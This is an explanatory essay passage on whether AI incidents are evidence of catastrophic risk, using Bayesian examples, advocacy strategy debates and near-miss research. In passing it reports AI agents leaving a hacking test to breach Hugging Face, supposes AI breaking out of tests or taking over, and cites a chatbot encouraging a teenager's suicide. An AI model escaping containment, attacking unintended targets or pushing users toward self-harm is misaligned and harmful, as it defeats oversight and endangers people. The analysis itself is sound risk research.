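The reply is that nobody can wait for the usual kind of evidence about extinction. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons", a play on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by using more of it. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, explains that societies can overcome the tragedy of the commons by learning from experience. A fishing town that empties its waters can agree on limits once the fish return,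 but a rare global catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that this inability to learn is a better reason for acting in advance than uncertainty is. Regulators were uncertain about new drugs in 1937, but the survivors of the elixir disaster could change the law. Wiener also expects the public, which often worries more than experts about risks it has experienced, to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes. American opinion in the autumn of 2026 fits this only partly, since most people said they were concerned about AI and human survival but few treated it as a leading political issue.

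Wiener warns of misplaced priorities and of precautions that reduce one catastrophic risk by increasing another. For example, strict rules in one country might slow its careful developers and let careless ones elsewhere take the lead.

If people can't learn from an extinction, they may learn from smaller events that have the same cause. This is the best argument for linking AI incidents to catastrophe, but it only supports linking incidents that share a cause with the catastrophe.

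### When an incident is evidence of a larger danger

Bayes' rule, used earlier to show why a small accident can reasonably cause alarm, can also show how much an AI incident should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that loss of control is a real danger, meaning that developers' methods will fail to control much more capable systems. Suppose also that the chance of an AI system breaking out of a test this year is 40% if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. If a breakout happens, the person's estimate should rise to

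*(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 31%*

Now suppose that a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide. A company that designs a chatbot to agree with users and keep them talking could cause such a death whether or not anyone will lose control of future systems. If the chances are 80% when the danger is real and 70% when it is not, the estimate rises only to

*(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 11%*

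The death is far worse than a breakout that injures nobody, but it is much weaker evidence about loss of control. An incident's value as evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if the danger is real than if it is not. That ratio is 4 for the breakout and about 1.1 for the death. It is close to 1 for a fake nude picture made by a classmate, because a person chose to misuse a tool that worked as intended. Data center noise has no bearing on loss of control.

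Linking an incident to a catastrophe informs people when both would have the same cause. People can disagree about causes even when they accept the same facts. A skeptic might say of the Hugging Face breach that models in a hacking test will sometimes attack the wrong target, however controllable future systems turn out to be. If the skeptic puts the chance of such a breach at 40% if future systems will be hard to control and 30% if they won't, the breach raises a 10% estimate that they will be hard to control to only 13%. To settle the disagreement, investigators would need to find out why the models left the test environment and whether a simple fix would stop more capable models from doing the same.

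The teenager's death may be better evidence for a different claim, such as that AI companies test their products too little before release. But inadequate testing would be only one step toward a catastrophe. Suppose the death raises the estimated chance that companies test too little from 50% to 80%, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 12% if they do and 8% if they don't. The estimated chance of a catastrophe then rises from 10% to 11.2%.

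Many weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Ten separate incidents, each as informative as the death in the example, would raise a 10% estimate to about 30%. But ten news stories about one flaw in one chatbot should count as roughly one piece of evidence. An availability cascade misleads people partly because they treat each story as new evidence.

Periods without incidents are also evidence. In the first example, a year without a breakout should lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%, because such a year is more likely if the danger is not real. An advocate who cites every incident but never mentions the years without one gives people only part of the evidence.

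### Arguments for and against linking

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns about jobs, children and relationships to create "policy demand". Legislators who hear complaints about AI from many groups would then pass broad measures, such as independent audits, safety tests before release, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. This strategy does not depend on any incident being evidence that AI could cause extinction. They compare it with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause. They describe the comparison as a heuristic, not a prediction.

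They also call public mobilization around everyday harms "necessary", which is too strong, since California passed SB 53 without a mass movement behind it. The claim is more convincing for stricter laws, which companies have more reason to fight. They advise campaigners to present each harm as evidence of a need for "systemic AI governance". That is easier to defend than calling each harm a sign of coming extinction, because a death linked to a chatbot may well show that nobody was checking the product.

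Others think that talk of extinction harms the people AI has already hurt. In 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that such talk diverts money and legislators' attention. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "ghost story" that distracts from what regulation needs to solve. For these critics, linking present harms to extinction could make matters worse by using a man's wrongful arrest to illustrate other people's fears.

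The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such a distraction in people's opinions, but Buolamwini's argument is about institutions. The evidence on institutions is thinner, but most of it also suggests little distraction. President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as tests of powerful models. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years. This is only one funder, and the 2023 grant might have been larger without the competing worry. Still, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, later said he had been wrong.

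People who see concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe as complementary point out that both groups want independent tests, more disclosure and companies to answer for the harm they cause. But the two groups may not benefit equally from each other's successes. Halting the development of more powerful AI would also postpone some harms to workers and children. Fixing a chatbot's bad advice would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely, and it could make the product more popular and bring in money to build stronger systems.

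The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects present harms to catastrophe more directly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, lost trust and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. On this view, a deepfake would be a small part of the catastrophe as well as a warning of it.

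An invented example shows how modest harms could combine. Suppose that a society collapses in a crisis only if its government, its power grid and its sources of reliable news all fail, and that each independently has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of collapse is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If AI triples each chance of failure to 30%, the chance of collapse rises 27-fold, to 2.7%.

Real societies also repair themselves, often because a harm has made people angry, and a collapse need not lead to extinction. Kasirzadeh shows that an accumulative catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely. Advocates could also stretch the argument to cover almost any complaint about AI. To use it honestly, they have to explain which safeguard a particular harm weakens and why people would not repair that safeguard in time.

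### Remedies that fit only the incident

Even a justified link between present incidents and catastrophe can lead to the wrong law, because legislators tend to address the immediate harm. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy could end with shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new abilities. The table compares several remedies.

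| Remedy | Effect on harm to chatbot users | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take a break | May help some users | None |
| Age limits | Protect children if companies enforce them | None |
| Tests before release | Help if testers look for dangerous conversations | Help if testers look for attempts to escape, and can contain them |
| Reports of incidents | Show which harms recur | Reveal early failures if companies must report small ones |
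| Liability | Compensates families and encourages care | Weak, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe |

Tests and reports can serve both purposes, but only if they are designed to. Testing how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers will not show whether the chatbot can break into other companies' computers. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so a rule that only required testing would not have prevented it. Liability is limited too, as Wiener's lecture also pointed out, because the threat of punishment does little to deter people from risking a catastrophe that might destroy the courts.

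A narrow fix can also make the larger danger harder to see. If a developer trains a model to stop the behavior that made the news, without learning what caused it, the model will seem safer while the cause remains.

Advocates can reply that institutions often expand beyond their first task. An agency that hires engineers to test chatbots for harm to children can later have them test for other dangers, which is much faster than starting from nothing after a warning. Remedies can also cover more than the incident that prompted them, as the meat inspection rule did after the 1993 hamburger outbreak.

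### Exaggerated frequency and lost trust

Trippenbach and colleagues note that, because of the availability heuristic, a case like Adam Raine's may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They recommend stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Their strategy comes closest to misleading people here, because the campaigner expects the audience to form an inaccurate belief and benefits from that belief.

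This error is easy to make because so many people use AI. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in 10 million of them each year. That is 50 people a year, enough for about one new story every week. A regular news reader could easily conclude that the chatbot is dangerous to most users.

A campaigner can reply that every story is true, that families deserve to be heard, and that 50 serious injuries a year are worth preventing if the remedy is cheap. Those are good reasons to tell the stories, but they don't justify leaving out how rare the harm is, or hiding that nobody knows how common it is. People can support a rule against a harm without believing that the harm is common.

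Parents who join a campaign to protect children may feel used if they learn that its organizers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that opponents could portray such campaigns as a moral panic. The risk is probably greatest when organizers conceal their wider aim, and Trippenbach and colleagues published theirs. Organizers can be open about both aims by telling parents that a proposed audit would protect their children now and might also help prevent something worse. Most message tests end too soon to show whether an audience would later feel misled.

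### False alarms

An advocate who calls an incident a warning shot may also lose credibility if nothing worse follows. But a warning can be justified even if most such warnings turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million and prevents $100 million of harm if a hurricane hits. Evacuating is worth the cost whenever the chance of a hit is above 1%. If officials evacuate each time the chance is 5%, they will be right every time, even though about 19 out of 20 evacuations will look like mistakes afterwards.

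People may be more forgiving of such mistakes than officials fear. In 1996 many residents of South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. When Hurricane Fran approached later in 1996, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in what people decided to do.

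People may be less patient with warnings about AI than with hurricane warnings. People in South Carolina could see that a real hurricane had struck the next state, so the forecast seemed reasonable. A hurricane arrives or turns away within days, while a warning of extinction usually has no date. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, and no disaster followed. Some people remember this as a false alarm and others as a sensible trial of caution, and it's impossible to tell from the outcome alone who is right.

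Advocates can reduce the damage by stating in advance what they expect. After several quiet years, they can still defend having said "This incident makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely than we thought", but not "This is how it begins".

### Near misses and false reassurance

People may also draw the opposite conclusion from an incident, that the danger is under control. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can make people less careful. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) compared how people judge managers whose projects succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Both students and NASA staff rated the lucky managers much like the successful ones. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people in organizations count near misses as successes and so feel safer, although the statistical risk has not changed.

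NASA made this kind of mistake with the space shuttle. Insulating foam had broken off and struck shuttles on many flights, and the shuttles had always returned safely. Managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Tinsley attributes such failures to learn partly to poor leadership and partly to more basic psychological causes.

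The same thing happens with natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance and were less willing to evacuate. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

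Some reassurance is reasonable. Suppose a town thinks its flood wall is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong wall would fail in 1% of severe storms and a weak one in 50%. If the wall survives a storm, the chance that it is weak falls to

*(0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.99) = 34%*

But suppose inspectors then find a deep crack. A storm would cause such a crack, without bringing the wall down, in 20% of weak walls and 2% of strong ones. Given both the crack and the wall's survival, the chance that the wall is weak rises to about 91%. The town stays dry with or without a crack, so residents who notice only that it stayed dry will relax when they should be repairing the wall.

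Whether people see a near miss as a warning seems to depend heavily on how someone describes it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined when near misses make people complacent and when they make them cautious. Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people see it as a disaster they avoided and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In the 2012 experiments, people told how an event had nearly caused harm were more likely to protect themselves than people told only that it had caused none. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article from an association of workplace health specialists, reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

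Repeating the odds may not correct this. Dillon believes that a near miss changes how dangerous an event feels more than how likely people think it is. So two people who agree on a storm's probability may prepare very differently.

Someone describing the Hugging Face breach could stress how little damage the agents did, or that a hospital might have fared worse. Both accounts may be true, and people could split over the breach as they did over Three Mile Island. Which account is the better guide depends on why the damage stayed small. If strong defenses stopped the agents, some reassurance is justified, but if the agents never tried to do anything worse, the next incident could be very different.

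The near-miss experiments concerned spacecraft and storms, and many of the choices were hypothetical, so they can't show how the public will react to an AI failure. They do suggest that a limited incident won't automatically alarm people. Somebody has to find out what nearly happened and explain it, which is difficult when the law lets companies keep most small incidents private.
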